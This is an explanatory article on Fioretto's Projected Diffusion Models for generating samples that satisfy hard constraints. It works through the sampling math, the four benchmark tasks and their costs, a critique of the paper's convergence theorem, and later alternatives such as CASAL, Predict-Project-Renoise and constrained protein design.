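# Ferdinando Fioretto on constraint-satisfying generation with projected diffusion models

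## How projected diffusion generates a sample under a constraint

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into an image, a molecule or a sequence of movements by removing the noise in many small steps. It learns from examples and produces outputs that statistically resemble them, but this doesn't guarantee that an output obeys a rule. A robot path can look like the paths in the training data and still clip the corner of a wall, and a synthetic micrograph of a material can look right but contain the wrong amount of empty space. Such errors may be acceptable in an illustration, but not in a path that a real robot will follow.

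Ferdinando Fioretto, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, leads a lab that tries to make generative models comply with constraints, physical principles and safety standards. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) introduced Projected Diffusion Models (PDM), a method that moves the unfinished output to the nearest permitted point after every sampling update. Fioretto announced the preprint in February 2024 as *Projected Generative Diffusion Models for Constraint Satisfaction*, and the final paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year.

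### How a diffusion model samples

Training starts with a forward process that gradually destroys the data. It takes a training example x₀ and, over T stages, shrinks it a little and adds Gaussian noise ε each time. The stages combine into one formula, so a programmer can jump straight to any noise level t:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. When αₜ = 0.25, for instance, the noisy point is the original multiplied by 0.5, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.87. At the last stage, almost nothing of the original remains.

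To reverse this process, the sampler uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data and points towards more likely samples. A neural network learns to estimate the score at every noise level. During training, x₀ and the added noise ε are known, so the target for a single example is −ε/√(1 − αₜ), a vector pointing from the noisy point back towards the clean one. The training loss is the squared distance between the network's output and this target, weighted by 1 − αₜ. During sampling, x₀ is unknown, and the network's output approximates the average of these targets over all the clean examples that could have produced the noisy point, and this average equals the score.

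Sampling then consists of many repetitions of one update, known as a Langevin step:

x ← x + γ · score(x) + √(2γ) · ε

Here γ is a small step size and ε is fresh standard normal noise. The score term moves the point towards more likely values. Without the noise term, every run would end at a peak of the distribution, and the model would keep producing the same few outputs. With the two terms in the proportion shown and small enough steps, the point spends time in each region, over a long run, roughly in proportion to how much of the data lies there. The sampler starts at the highest noise level, where the distribution is smooth and easy to move around in. It makes a batch of updates, then carries the point to the next lower level. The partly denoised point at each intermediate stage is a noisy sample.

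None of this takes a constraint into account, so if a wall stands in a region to which the network assigns high probability, the update goes through the wall.

### The usual remedies

A hard constraint is a requirement that every output must meet, rather than one that outputs should tend to meet. Outputs that meet it are called feasible, and together they form the feasible set, written C. Before 2024, an engineer with a hard constraint and a diffusion model had several options, and Christopher and colleagues object to each of them.

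The most common alternative is a conditional model, which receives the desired property as an input. The sampler usually evaluates the network once with the property and once with a blank in its place, then mixes the two estimates using a weight that sets how strongly the property counts. This shifts the whole distribution of outputs towards the property, which makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because no step checks or corrects an output. In a task about a falling object, Christopher and colleagues tracked the distance to the feasible set during sampling and found that it shrank to zero under PDM but not under the conditional model. Conditioning also needs labelled data for the property, and often additional classifiers or regression models, which is an obstacle if the engineer wants a value that no training example has. A user can still combine conditioning with projection,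 since the updates of a conditional model can be projected just as well as those of any other.

Final-step projection samples in the ordinary way, then makes a single correction at the end by replacing the output with the nearest point in the feasible set. If the projection is exact, the result satisfies the constraint. But because sampling ignores the constraint until then, the correction can be large, and no later step repairs the damage it does. For example, a picture with far too few dark pixels gets all the missing ones at once, whether or not they make sense there. On the materials task in the 2024 paper, final-step projection had an FID (Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated samples are from real ones, where lower is better) of 41.7, compared with 30.7 for PDM.

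Some engineers replace the single projection with a full optimization solver that starts from the model's output. This works when they can write the goal as a formula, as they can for the shortest path between two points. It helps much less when the goal is an image that looks like a real micrograph, because the only formula for that is the diffusion model.

Christopher and colleagues argue that training only on examples that satisfy the constraint does not ensure that every output will satisfy it, because sampling is random. The network also learns only an approximation of the data, which blurs sharp boundaries. In scientific work, there may be no such examples to train on, because the goal is to generate a material with a property that nobody has yet observed.

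Before PDM, some image generators clipped pixel values to the valid range during sampling to stop numerical errors from building up. This clipping is a projection onto a very simple feasible set. PDM applies the same operation with any set the user can project onto.

### The projected update

Christopher and colleagues arrive at the method by treating the sampler as an optimizer. Ordinary sampling, on this reading, climbs the log-probability at each noise level in turn. With a constraint the goal stays the same, but the solution has to lie in C:

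minimize Σₜ −log q(xₜ | x₀), subject to xₜ ∈ C at every t

The symbol q(xₜ | x₀) stands for the distribution of noisy points at level t, and minimizing its negative logarithm means looking for likely points. The paper argues that the random term becomes negligible as the steps shrink, leaving plain gradient ascent. But the score is multiplied by γ and the noise by √(2γ), so a smaller step does not by itself make the noise small relative to the gradient. The sampler is therefore still drawing random samples rather than finding a maximum. The optimization view contributes projected gradient descent, a textbook method that takes an ordinary step and then returns to the feasible set.

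The projection itself is a small optimization problem:

P(x) = the point y in C that minimizes ‖y − x‖²

A feasible point is its own nearest feasible point, so projection doesn't change it. For any other point x, the squared distance ‖y − x‖² to the nearest feasible point y measures how badly x violates the constraint.

The difficulty of the problem depends mostly on whether C is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to any x, and standard solvers find it reliably. Paths around a pillar do not form a convex set, because one path may pass on the left and another on the right, while the path halfway between them runs into the pillar. In a nonconvex set, several points may be equally near x, and a solver may return a point that is nearest only among its neighbours or fail to find a feasible one.

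Putting the Langevin step inside the projection gives the update that defines PDM:

x ← P( x + γₜ · score(x, t) + √(2γₜ) · ε )

The full procedure runs this update M times at each noise level.

1. Draw a starting point of pure Gaussian noise and set t = T, the highest noise level.
2. Set the step size to γₜ = σₜ² / (2σₘₐₓ²), where σₜ is the noise level at t and σₘₐₓ is its value at T.
3. Draw fresh noise, evaluate the score network at the current point, take the Langevin step and project the result onto C.
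4. Repeat the third step until there have been M updates at this level.
5. Lower t by one, keep the current point and go back to the second step. After the updates at t = 1, output the point.

The step size γₜ starts at one half and falls with the square of the noise level σₜ. Since √(2γₜ) equals σₜ/σₘₐₓ, the random kick shrinks in proportion to the noise level. When the noise level has dropped to a tenth of its initial value, γₜ is 0.005 and the kick is a tenth of its initial size. Later updates therefore tend to carry the point less far outside the feasible set, and the projections make smaller corrections.

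PDM's last operation before output is a projection, so the output is feasible if that projection is exact. Projecting only at the final step gives the same guarantee. With an exact projection, the hundreds of earlier projections in PDM therefore improve realism rather than compliance, because after each correction the score network gets further updates in which to fit the rest of the sample around it. When the constraint set C is non-convex and the solver can fail, the earlier projections can also help with compliance, since the last projection starts from a point already close to C.

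The other feature is that PDM projects the noisy sample, although the user cares only about the finished output. Early in sampling, the sample is mostly noise, and a rule about wall clearances or pixel counts has little meaning when applied to it. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that projecting such samples pulls them away from the distribution the network has learned.

The method is training-free, meaning the user applies it when sampling from an already trained model and leaves the weights unchanged. A new constraint requires only a new projection routine. The forward process is also unchanged. The authors conjecture that building constraints into it would make training more computationally demanding and the samples worse.

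### An example in one dimension

Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-probability is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the score is −x. The forward process above turns a standard normal variable into another standard normal variable, so the same score holds at every noise level. The constraint x ≥ 1 makes the feasible set a half-line, which is convex. Projection raises any value below 1 to 1 and leaves other values unchanged. With a fixed step size of γ = 0.1, the noise is multiplied by √0.2, about 0.447.

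| Start | Noise ε | Score term | Noise term | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.224 | 0.856 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.179 | 1.079 | 1.079 |

In the first update, the score and the noise both push the point down and out of the feasible set, so the projection moves it back to the boundary. In the second update, which starts there, the score still pulls the point towards 0, where the data are densest, but the noise happens to outweigh it. The result is feasible, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

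On the same problem, projecting only at the final step would move every draw below 1 to exactly 1, which is about 84 percent of draws from a standard normal distribution. With PDM, the point can move off the boundary at later steps, but some pile-up remains because an update from x = 1 lands below 1 about 59 percent of the time and is projected back to 1. The ideal target is the constrained distribution, meaning the data distribution restricted to the feasible set and rescaled, which has no such spike at 1.

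For this toy problem, an easier way to sample the constrained distribution exactly is to draw ordinary samples and discard those below 1, which keeps roughly one in six. Robot planners that sample a large batch of paths and pick a collision-free one work in much the same way. This approach becomes impractical when feasible samples are rare. Samples may never meet an exact requirement, such as an object's precise position in each video frame, no matter how many are drawn, and in such cases projection is worth the extra computation.

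### What the user has to choose

PDM users supply a trained score network and a projection routine. They also have to choose several settings, and the 2024 paper more often gives reasons for these settings than rules for choosing them.

Christopher and colleagues suggest skipping projection in the early updates when speed matters. They describe a trade-off between sample quality and the computation needed to project through all the remaining iterations. Starting early steers the sample while it is still easy to change and gives the network more updates to adapt to the constraint. A later start saves computation and avoids projecting a sample that is mostly noise. The final sample still satisfies the constraint as long as the last update ends in an exact projection. If that is the only projection left, PDM becomes final-step projection and its samples lose realism. The paper gives no general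 rule for when to start, so a user has to try several starting noise levels and compare the samples and running times.

The appendix uses T = 10 noise levels with M = 100 iterations at each, which makes 1,000 network evaluations per sample and, if every update ends in a projection, 1,000 projections. More iterations give the sample longer to settle at each noise level, and the convergence argument assumes that M is as large as necessary. Fioretto and his coauthors also report that M can often go below 100, or that one can project only at some of the iterations. They skipped some projections in their own timing runs for the tasks whose projections ran on CPUs instead of GPUs. Projections that only sort pixels add little time, but those that call an external solver can take up most of the run time. The slowest of the four test tasks took over eleven minutes per sample.

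Warm-starting applies only to iterative solvers, which improve a first guess until they find the nearest feasible point. A warm start uses the solution from an earlier update as that guess. Successive noisy samples differ little, particularly late in the process, so the old solution is usually close to the new one. Christopher and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the overhead, and it has little downside when the set is convex. When the set is non-convex, the guess can also influence which solution the solver finds. For example, a path that has gone left around a pillar will probably keep going left, which adds stability but may make the sampler less likely to produce paths on the other side.

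The last choice is the model's training objective, which may already be fixed if the user downloads a trained model. PDM assumes a network trained by score matching, the loss described earlier. Many diffusion models are instead trained with a variational lower bound, which teaches the network to predict the noise in a sample. When Christopher and colleagues tried repeated projection with such a model, the results were far worse on both tasks they report.

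| Task | FID with score matching | FID with variational bound |
|---|---|---|
| Falling object in video frames | 26.5 | 113.8 |
| Material microstructures | 30.7 | 388.2 |

They explain the gap on theoretical grounds: projection suits a sampler that follows gradients, and score matching trains the network to supply gradients. This is hard to accept as it stands, because dividing a noise prediction by −√(1 − αₜ) turns it into a score, and that substitution makes the two training losses printed in the paper algebraically identical. The full variational bound weights the noise levels differently, but the best prediction at each level is the same. Another difference between the two set-ups, perhaps the noise schedule or the sampling rule, may well explain much of the gap, and the appendix has no experiments that vary these separately.

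The sampler matters even among models trained on the score. Christopher and colleagues also adapted PDM to later score-based models built on stochastic differential equations, where the step size adapts to the current gradient instead of shrinking steadily. On the falling-object task, this version scored 24.2, slightly better than the standard one. (The appendix calls the figure an inception score, but the comparison only makes sense if it is an FID.) They found it less stable in other settings, and their argument that projections require steadily less computation does not cover it. For a first attempt, the safest course is to copy the combination they tested most, a score-matching network with a step size that falls at every noise level. Someone who has only a noise-predicting model can convert its output to a score and try PDM, but should check the samples, since they may all satisfy the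 constraint and still look nothing like the data.

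## Building the projection and testing it on four problems

Most of a PDM user's work goes into writing the projection. Christopher and colleagues wrote four projections for their 2024 paper. One sorts pixels, one cuts out a ball and pastes it elsewhere, and two call a numerical solver. The paper's supplement contains the code and data for all four.

On each task, they compared PDM with up to three alternatives: a conditional model suited to the task, the same model with a correction after sampling, and PDM's score network with projection only at the final step. They measured how many samples met the constraint within a given tolerance and also reported FID on three of the tasks.

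### Porosity in material images

A material's porosity is the share of it that consists of voids. Porosity affects how the material behaves, and imaging real specimens is slow and expensive, so engineers would like to generate realistic images with a porosity they choose. Christopher and colleagues had little training data, only patches of 64 × 64 pixels cut from a single microscope image, which they enlarged to 256 × 256. They then asked the model for images with porosities from 10 to 50 percent, at levels that the training patches did not have.

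Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a pixel below 0 counts as part of a pore. The projection counts the pore pixels. If the number is wrong, it changes the pixels with values closest to 0 until the number is right, leaving the darkest and brightest pixels unchanged.

Suppose an image has four pixels with the values −0.8, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Pixels below 0 count as pores, so the porosity is 50 percent. Reducing it to 25 percent means raising one of the two pore pixels to 0. Raising −0.1 moves the image by a squared distance of 0.01, while raising −0.8 would move it by 0.64. The projection makes the smaller change and returns −0.8, 0, 0.2 and 0.9.

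To go up to 75 percent, the program has to lower the 0.2 pixel to slightly below 0, because a pixel at exactly 0 does not count as a pore. A full-size image has 65,536 pixels, and 30 percent of that is 19,660.8, so the program also has to round the target to a whole number of pixels.

PDM met the porosity target exactly, while the conditional model often missed it over 100 runs. Their FIDs were about the same, at 30.7 for PDM and 31.7 for the conditional model. Projecting only once at the end gave FIDs of 41.7 with PDM's network and 46.4 with the conditional model. The spreads are wide, from 6.8 for PDM to 15.6 for the conditional model, so these averages alone are weak evidence that PDM produces better images than final-step projection. However, the images themselves also support this, as the authors judged those corrected at the end unusable for this purpose.

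FID is also an awkward measure here, because no real images had the requested porosities. If the reference set was the original data, even an otherwise perfect image with the right porosity would differ from it. A more useful check in the appendix compares the distributions of three measurements of the crystals and voids. On these, PDM came closer to the real material than the conditional model, which produced some kinds of structure too often or too rarely.

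### Human motion on a flat floor

The second test used HumanML3D, a dataset of 14,616 recorded motions with text descriptions. Motion generators often let a figure's feet sink into the floor or hover above it. Christopher and colleagues required the figure's lowest point to be exactly at floor height and fixed the lengths of the torso and limbs. The length constraints prevent a program from correcting a sunken foot by moving the foot alone, which would shorten the leg. Moving one joint therefore affects its neighbours, and the researchers used an interior-point solver, a general-purpose iterative optimizer.

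Christopher and colleagues compared their results with those published in *PhysDiff* (2022), in which Ye Yuan and colleagues correct motions with a physics simulator. At a few sampling steps, PhysDiff has a simulated body imitate the model's prediction of the finished motion, then replaces the prediction with the body's movement. The table combines the figures from both papers. MotionDiffuse and MDM are ordinary motion generators, and Christopher and colleagues adapted their network from MotionDiffuse.

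| Method | FID | Sinking (mm) | Floating (mm) | Foot sliding (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionDiffuse | 0.63 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| PhysDiff with MotionDiffuse | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| PhysDiff with MDM, last four steps | 0.43 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 0.51 |
| PhysDiff with MDM, three early steps and one late | 0.51 | 0.92 | 3.17 | 0.46 |
| PDM | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | not reported |

PDM is the only method here with no violations. Christopher and colleagues call its FID on par with the state of the art, but it is somewhat worse than the 0.63 of their own conditional model and clearly worse than PhysDiff's. The PhysDiff results they quote as the best all use MDM. They left out the most relevant comparison, the PhysDiff version built on MotionDiffuse, whose motions float about half as much. That version also improves on the FID of the generator it started from, while PDM made the FID worse.

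With a working solver, the zeros were almost guaranteed, because the projection enforces the same two quantities that the test measures. PDM's results don't include a measurement of foot sliding, which the projection does not control, and a foot can slide while staying level with the floor. The rule may even be too strict, since the figure could never jump if the rule applied to every frame.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of corrections. Physical errors kept falling as they added more, but realism improved at first and then got worse, because the additional corrections came early in sampling. At that stage the model's prediction is close to an average of all motions, with little body movement, and they suspect that correcting it pushes the sample away from realistic motion. Four corrections in the last four steps worked best. Correcting only the finished motion also worked poorly,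 because a figure that has already lost its balance is hard to fix. These results come from correcting the clean prediction rather than the noisy sample, but they are a good reason to try starting the projections late in PDM.

### Paths around obstacles

In the third test, the model has to generate a short path across a flat map without hitting anything. It outputs a series of points, and straight segments between them form the path. Christopher and colleagues added obstacles that were absent during training, so some of the training paths would now collide with them.

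For a round obstacle, the closest point of every path segment must be at least one radius from the centre. Checking only the ends of each segment isn't enough. A segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0) goes through a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0.5), because its middle is only 0.5 units from the centre, though both ends are more than 2 units away. The authors built obstacles of other shapes out of several circles, which is simple to program but can make the paths a little longer than necessary.

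The set of feasible paths is not convex, and PDM again uses an interior-point solver to compute the projection. The conditional model, from João Carvalho and colleagues' *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2023), steers unfinished paths away from obstacles by following the gradient of a collision penalty. With a single sample per problem, PDM found a collision-free path every time on both maps. The conditional model succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on one map and 53.3 percent on the other. Path lengths were similar.

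Applying a solver once to the conditional model's finished paths left the success rates at 77.1 and 53.3 percent. The average path lengths were also identical to the last printed digit, so the solver apparently repaired nothing. Christopher and colleagues attribute this to local infeasibility. Suppose a finished path runs straight through a wall made of overlapping circles. Pushing a point out of one circle pushes it into the next, and getting around the wall would require moving a long stretch of the path at once. A solver guided by the effects of small moves can get stuck with the path still inside the wall. PDM starts projecting while the path is still mostly noise and its route is not yet set. Between projections, the score network pulls the points back towards a sensible path, giving the solver a new starting point each time.

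This is good evidence that repeated projection can succeed where a single one fails, but much weaker evidence that anyone should plan paths this way, because the comparison leaves out ordinary planning software. Carvalho and colleagues did test a classical planner, RRT-Connect, on their own two-dimensional map. It grows branching paths from the start and the goal until they meet, and it solved every problem. It took 4.7 seconds to produce 100 paths, or 8.0 seconds with additional obstacles, while PDM took 383 seconds to produce one. The maps and hardware differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. RRT-Connect's paths tend to be longer and jerkier, so they may need smoothing afterwards.

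Carvalho and colleagues also ran 25 paths on a real robot arm after discarding those that collided in their computer model. Six of the 25 still hit an obstacle, and the team suspects this happened because it had approximated the robot's shape with spheres. PDM would have the same problem, since its projection can only be exact for the shapes the user enters.

### A falling ball on Earth and on the Moon

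In the last test, the model generates short videos of an object falling under gravity. Christopher and colleagues made 1,000 training videos of six frames each. In all of them, the object starts at rest from a random position and falls under Earth's gravity. They then asked the model for videos with the gravity of the Moon and of other planets.

The constraint sets the object's position in each frame. In every frame, the speed grows by the acceleration a, and the position changes by the speed at the start of the frame plus a/2. Starting from rest, the object has therefore fallen a·n²/2 after n frames. If a were 6 pixels per frame squared on Earth, the object would fall 27 pixels in three frames. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, it would fall 4.5 pixels.

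The projection works in two steps. It first finds the object's pixels, stores their pattern and paints them white to erase the object. It then redraws the pattern centred on the correct position. A frame that already has the object in the right place comes back unchanged, as it should with a projection. But the paper does not show that the redrawn frame is the nearest feasible one, and its description does not explain how the program finds the object in a sample that is still mostly noise. The routine is better thought of as a sensible hand-written repair.

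Repairing only at the end leaves a white outline where the erased object used to be. PDM's later updates can blend that patch into the background, so its FID is better, at 26.5, against 52.5 for final-step projection and 53.0 for the conditional model with one repair at the end. The conditional model without repair had the best FID, 22.5, but it never placed the object exactly right, and its errors grew when the gravity changed.

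The projection supplies the law of motion, so PDM's results on the Moon don't show that it learned to simulate lunar gravity. The user calculates where the object belongs in each frame, and the program puts it there. Switching from Earth to the Moon means changing one number in that calculation. The conditional model had to infer the movement from two real frames after training only on Earth's gravity, so it isn't surprising that it failed on the Moon.

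The network supplies the appearance of the object and its surroundings, and keeps them looking right as the projection moves the object. Even this is fairly easy here, because the training videos start from random positions and so probably show the object at most heights. A single frame from the Moon also looks much like one from Earth. A harder test would include something that depends on the object's position but does not appear in the constraint, such as a shadow. The network would then have to make the shadow match the position set by the projection.

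### What the projections cost

The times are the seconds taken to generate one sample on two NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, with the motion and path solvers running on two CPU cores.

| Task | PDM | Final-step projection | Conditional model | Conditional model, corrected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 26.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Human motion | 682.4 | – | 13.8 | – |
| Paths | 383.4 | – | 0.56 | 106.4 |
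| Falling object | 48.9 | 27.6 | 35.3 | 36.6 |

For materials, PDM takes almost 50% longer than the conditional model, but hardly any of the difference comes from projection. Projecting only at the final step with the same network takes 26.0 seconds, so the hundreds of additional projections add less than one second. The rest of the difference comes from using a different model and sampler. For the falling object, repeated projection adds about 21 seconds.

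The solvers are far slower. PDM takes about 50 times as long as the conditional model for motion and nearly 700 times as long for paths. This also weakens the paper's argument that PhysDiff depends on a computationally demanding simulator. Yuan and colleagues report that PhysDiff takes 51.6 seconds to generate a single motion, on different hardware, and less than 2 seconds per motion when it generates 256 at once.

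Christopher and colleagues reply that they did not optimize their code, and that moving the path solver from CPUs to GPUs could make it much faster. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also describe their times as an upper bound, which is doubtful for the motion and path experiments because they skipped some projections in those runs.

Fewer updates would save time on any task. The preprint *Projected Generative Diffusion Models for Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) reports that 80 updates per noise level gave the most consistently good FIDs across ten random seeds, and that going beyond 120 helped little or not at all. The best point to start projecting varied from seed to seed.

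### What a user should measure

Anyone trying PDM on a new problem should first measure constraint violations, at a stated tolerance and in units that matter for the application. The PhysDiff measurements, for example, allow 5 mm for errors in the body's geometry. It's best to measure violations with a separate program, and with a more detailed model of the robot or the scene if there is one. Otherwise a mistake in the projection will also be in the test, which will then show zero violations even if the outputs break the real constraints.

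Samples with low constraint violations can still be unrealistic. FID is a reasonable first measure of realism if the reference examples satisfy the constraint. If none do, as with the porosity levels, the user can compare features that the constraint does not restrict, such as the shapes of the voids. For human motion, foot sliding would be an obvious choice.

Diversity needs its own measurement because a planner could find a safe path every time and still always pass obstacles on the left. Christopher and colleagues did not report a separate diversity score for any of the four tasks. The later paper *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) reports how often a batch contains at least one valid path, what share of all the paths is valid, and how much the paths differ. *SimDiff* (2025), a motion generator, also has separate results for physical errors, realism, diversity and speed. A method can also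 produce varied, realistic and feasible samples in the wrong proportions. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) lists this as a separate failure from broken constraints and samples unlike anything in the original distribution.

Running times are most informative when measured per usable sample, including the time spent on rejected samples. On a problem where half of the conditional model's paths collide, it takes two draws on average to get a collision-free path. At 0.56 seconds per draw, that is about 1.1 seconds, compared with more than six minutes for PDM.

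## What is guaranteed, how projection distorts samples, and later repairs

A PDM user may want every output to satisfy the constraint and the outputs to be as varied and realistic as the constrained distribution. Matching the distribution is much harder than satisfying the constraint, which is fairly easy. Christopher and colleagues present a theorem and two corollaries for convex feasible sets, which they say help show that PDM's samples converge to the most likely feasible point. The results establish less than that, and a model that always produced the most likely point would be of little use.

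### The theorem and its corollaries

Theorem 5.2 compares two updates at the same noise level, one from the sampler's current point and the other from the projection of that point. After enough iterations, the update from the projected point ends, on average, at least as close to the feasible set as the other. The number of iterations is enough when the sampler's next gradient step brings it as close to the most likely point as any single gradient step from a feasible point could.

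The theorem assumes that both the feasible set and the score are convex. The score is a gradient, and gradients are not normally described as convex. The proof relies on the problem having one optimum, so the intended assumption is probably log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability never curves upwards. A bell curve is log-concave, but a distribution with several separate clusters is not.

The proof also has gaps. It assumes the sampler settles at the most likely point, but a sampler that adds fresh noise at every update doesn't do that. In the earlier example of normal data with the constraint x ≥ 1, the theorem's condition holds only while x is between −1 and 1, and an ordinary sampler is outside that range about a third of the time, however long it runs. To handle the noise, the proof relies on its mean being zero. That isn't enough, because the same noise can increase the average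 squared distance to the set more from one starting point than from another.

Under Corollary 5.3, an update from a feasible point ends within any chosen tolerance of the feasible set if it happens late enough in sampling. This is plausible because the step size shrinks towards zero, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the bound can hold only on average or with high probability. The corollary limits how far one update can leave the set, but not how far the series of projections can pull a sample away from realistic data.

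Corollary 5.4 guarantees that PDM's outputs are feasible for any convex set, whatever the distribution of the data. This adds little, because any method that ends with an exact projection, including final-step projection, gives feasible outputs even if the set isn't convex.

### The porosity constraint is not convex

The porosity constraint in the materials task is not convex, although Christopher and colleagues list that task and the human motion task among those where the guarantee for convex sets is important. For example, if exactly one pixel in a two-pixel image must be negative, then (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are both feasible, but their midpoint, (0, 0), is not because it has no negative pixel.

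The motion constraints fail the same check. If an arm of fixed length points left in one pose and right in another, it has zero length in the average of the two.

The exact porosity results still hold because sorting the pixels by their distance from the threshold gives the smallest correction, even though the constraint set is not convex. For motion, constraint satisfaction depends on a numerical solver that found a feasible pose in the reported runs but is not guaranteed to find one in general.

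### Feasible samples in the wrong proportions

The claim about the most likely point depends on the argument that sampling turns into gradient ascent as its steps shrink. But for a score of fixed size, the noise shrinks more slowly than the gradient step. At x = 1 in the normal example, the noise is about 4.5 times the size of the gradient step when γ = 0.1 and about 45 times when γ = 0.001. In real data the score often grows as the noise level falls, which can keep the ratio roughly constant, but the noise still isn't negligible.

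In *HardFlow*, Li, Alim and Azizan (2025) make the related objection that the gradient-ascent interpretation relies on particular noise and step-size schedules and does not extend to many other samplers. They also consider it needlessly restrictive to keep the whole sampling path feasible when only its endpoint matters. Their method adjusts the path so that the endpoint meets the constraint.

In the normal example, the most likely feasible point is 1, so a perfect optimizer would return 1 every time. The constrained distribution, however, has a mean of 1.53. Final-step projection puts 84 percent of its samples at 1, and the mean of all its samples is only 1.08.

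Repeated projection can do much better here. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues, 2025) cites 2015 guarantees by Sébastien Bubeck, Ronen Eldan and Joseph Lehec. For a log-concave density on a convex set, projected Langevin sampling approaches the constrained distribution if the steps are small enough and it runs for long enough. The normal example has such a density and set. A standard approximation for random walks at a barrier gives the long-run share of samples that equal exactly 1 as about 1.5√γ, or roughly 5 percent for γ = 0.001 and 0.5 percent for γ = 0.00001.

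Small steps need many updates, however. At γ = 0.00001, the noise from 100 updates moves a sample by only about 0.045 in total. If samples piled up at the boundary in earlier stages, the last 100 updates will spread them over only a narrow band next to it. PDM's usual 100 updates per noise level may therefore be too few even for a problem that satisfies the theory's assumptions, and most real data are not log-concave.

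### What other researchers measured

Blanke and colleagues tested projection on a nonconvex set. They sampled a simulated field on a 100 × 100 grid and fixed its total energy, which confines the field to the surface of a sphere. The unconstrained distribution had two groups of fields, and only one could naturally reach the required energy. Over 1,000 runs, projected Langevin sampling always met the constraint but left many samples in the wrong group. Projecting onto a sphere rescales a field without changing its pattern, so a field from the wrong group gets the right energy but stays in that group.

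That test used ordinary Langevin sampling at a single noise level. PDM starts at high noise, where separate groups blur together, so it might find the right group more often. But Blanke and colleagues also saw distortion with a diffusion model. When they reconstructed a fluid-like system from sparse measurements, projected diffusion preserved mass and energy but added high-frequency artifacts that made the states physically implausible. Their model worked on compressed data and projected only approximately, so this is weaker evidence about the 2024 algorithm.

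Their alternative, CASAL, keeps two copies of each sample. The first moves with the score, the noise and a pull towards the second, and it can cross infeasible regions. The program projects the second copy onto the feasible set and uses it as the output. CASAL matched the reference distribution closely in the energy test, but its convergence proof also requires a convex set and a log-concave density.

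Omer Rochman-Sharabi and Gilles Louppe, in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, identify a problem with projecting noisy samples even when the set is convex. Suppose x₀ comes from the normal distribution restricted to x ≥ 1, and αₜ = 0.25. The noisy version is 0.5x₀ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, and about 60 percent of such points are below 1. These are correct noisy versions of feasible data, but PDM would move them all to 1.

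Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR) instead looks for a noisy point from which the network predicts a feasible clean output. It adds the right amount of noise back to that prediction and repeats the process several times at each noise level. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that an ideal version, which draws a random feasible output instead of using a single prediction, converges to the correct noisy distribution. The practical version keeps some bias no matter how many times it repeats the process. It also needs a constraint with a usable gradient, so it can't directly handle a pixel count like the one that defines porosity.

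They compared PPR with PDM on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. The sine of each generated solution had to match that of a reference solution at three points in time. With a tolerance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ on the sum of squared errors, 82.7 percent of PPR's samples and 0.8 percent of PDM's were feasible. On two-dimensional data, with a tolerance of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on a different constraint function, the figures were 79.0 and 1.4 percent.

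These numbers are weak evidence of what PDM can achieve with a good projection, because an exact final projection would have made every sample feasible. The sine constraint even has a simple exact projection, which replaces each constrained value with the nearest number that has the required sine. The low score must come from an approximate solver or from a sampling step after the last projection.

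The paper doesn't make clear which it was. It classifies PDM as projecting the noisy sample, but its discussion of the experiments groups PDM with methods that project the clean prediction. The appendix lists PDM's 384 diffusion steps and 24,576 network calls but doesn't describe its projection routine. It also reports that PDM's feasibility rises to 56.9 percent when the average includes two easier constraints, compared with 86.9 percent for PPR. If the three constraints are weighted equally, PDM satisfied the two easier ones about 85 percent of the time.

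The criticism of sample quality is harder to dismiss. PDM's wave solutions had sudden jumps, and their average error was 1.14, compared with 0.50 for PPR. An exact sine projection would not fix this by itself, since it changes the solution at three times but not at the neighbouring times.

### Correcting the prediction and adding noise again

Fioretto's group also moved away from projecting noisy samples. Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, accept that such projections bias the samples and can trap a solver when the constraints are not convex. Their method uses RFdiffusion, an existing model that generates protein backbones, and repeats three operations:

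1. The network predicts the clean structure from the current noisy one.
2. A solver moves the prediction towards the feasible set.
3. The sampler adds noise to the corrected structure, using the forward formula for the next lower noise level.

In the second operation, the solver minimizes ‖x − x̂‖²/(2η) + (λ/2) · d(x)², where x̂ is the prediction and d(x) is the distance from x to the feasible set. This moves x̂ a fraction λη/(1 + λη) of the way to the nearest feasible point. If the prediction is 0.4 and the constraint is x ≥ 1, then λη = 1 gives 0.7 and λη = 9 gives 0.94. The weight λ can start low, while predictions are still poor, and increase until the last correction is a full projection.

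Proteins need a further step because repairing a long-range contact can break the local geometry. The solver keeps one copy of the backbone for bond lengths and angles and another for the long-range requirements, then pulls the copies together. One round per diffusion step worked best. In a test on one protein, three rounds reduced the share of realistic structures from 80 percent to 40.7 percent, because the solver's corrections began to outweigh the network's updates.

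The main test involved PDZ domains, small protein modules that bind the tail of another protein. The model had to extend a domain so that it formed additional bonds with the tail, within 0.2 ångströms of the ideal length and 10 degrees of the ideal angles. Christopher and colleagues generated 31,000 designs with their method and 31,000 with each of three alternatives. All the designs from their method met the constraints, and none from the alternatives did. Only 21.0 percent of their method's designs were also realistic enough to use, rising to as much as 83.0 percent for well-posed targets. Producing a usable design took an average of 935 minutes on a slice of an A100 processor.

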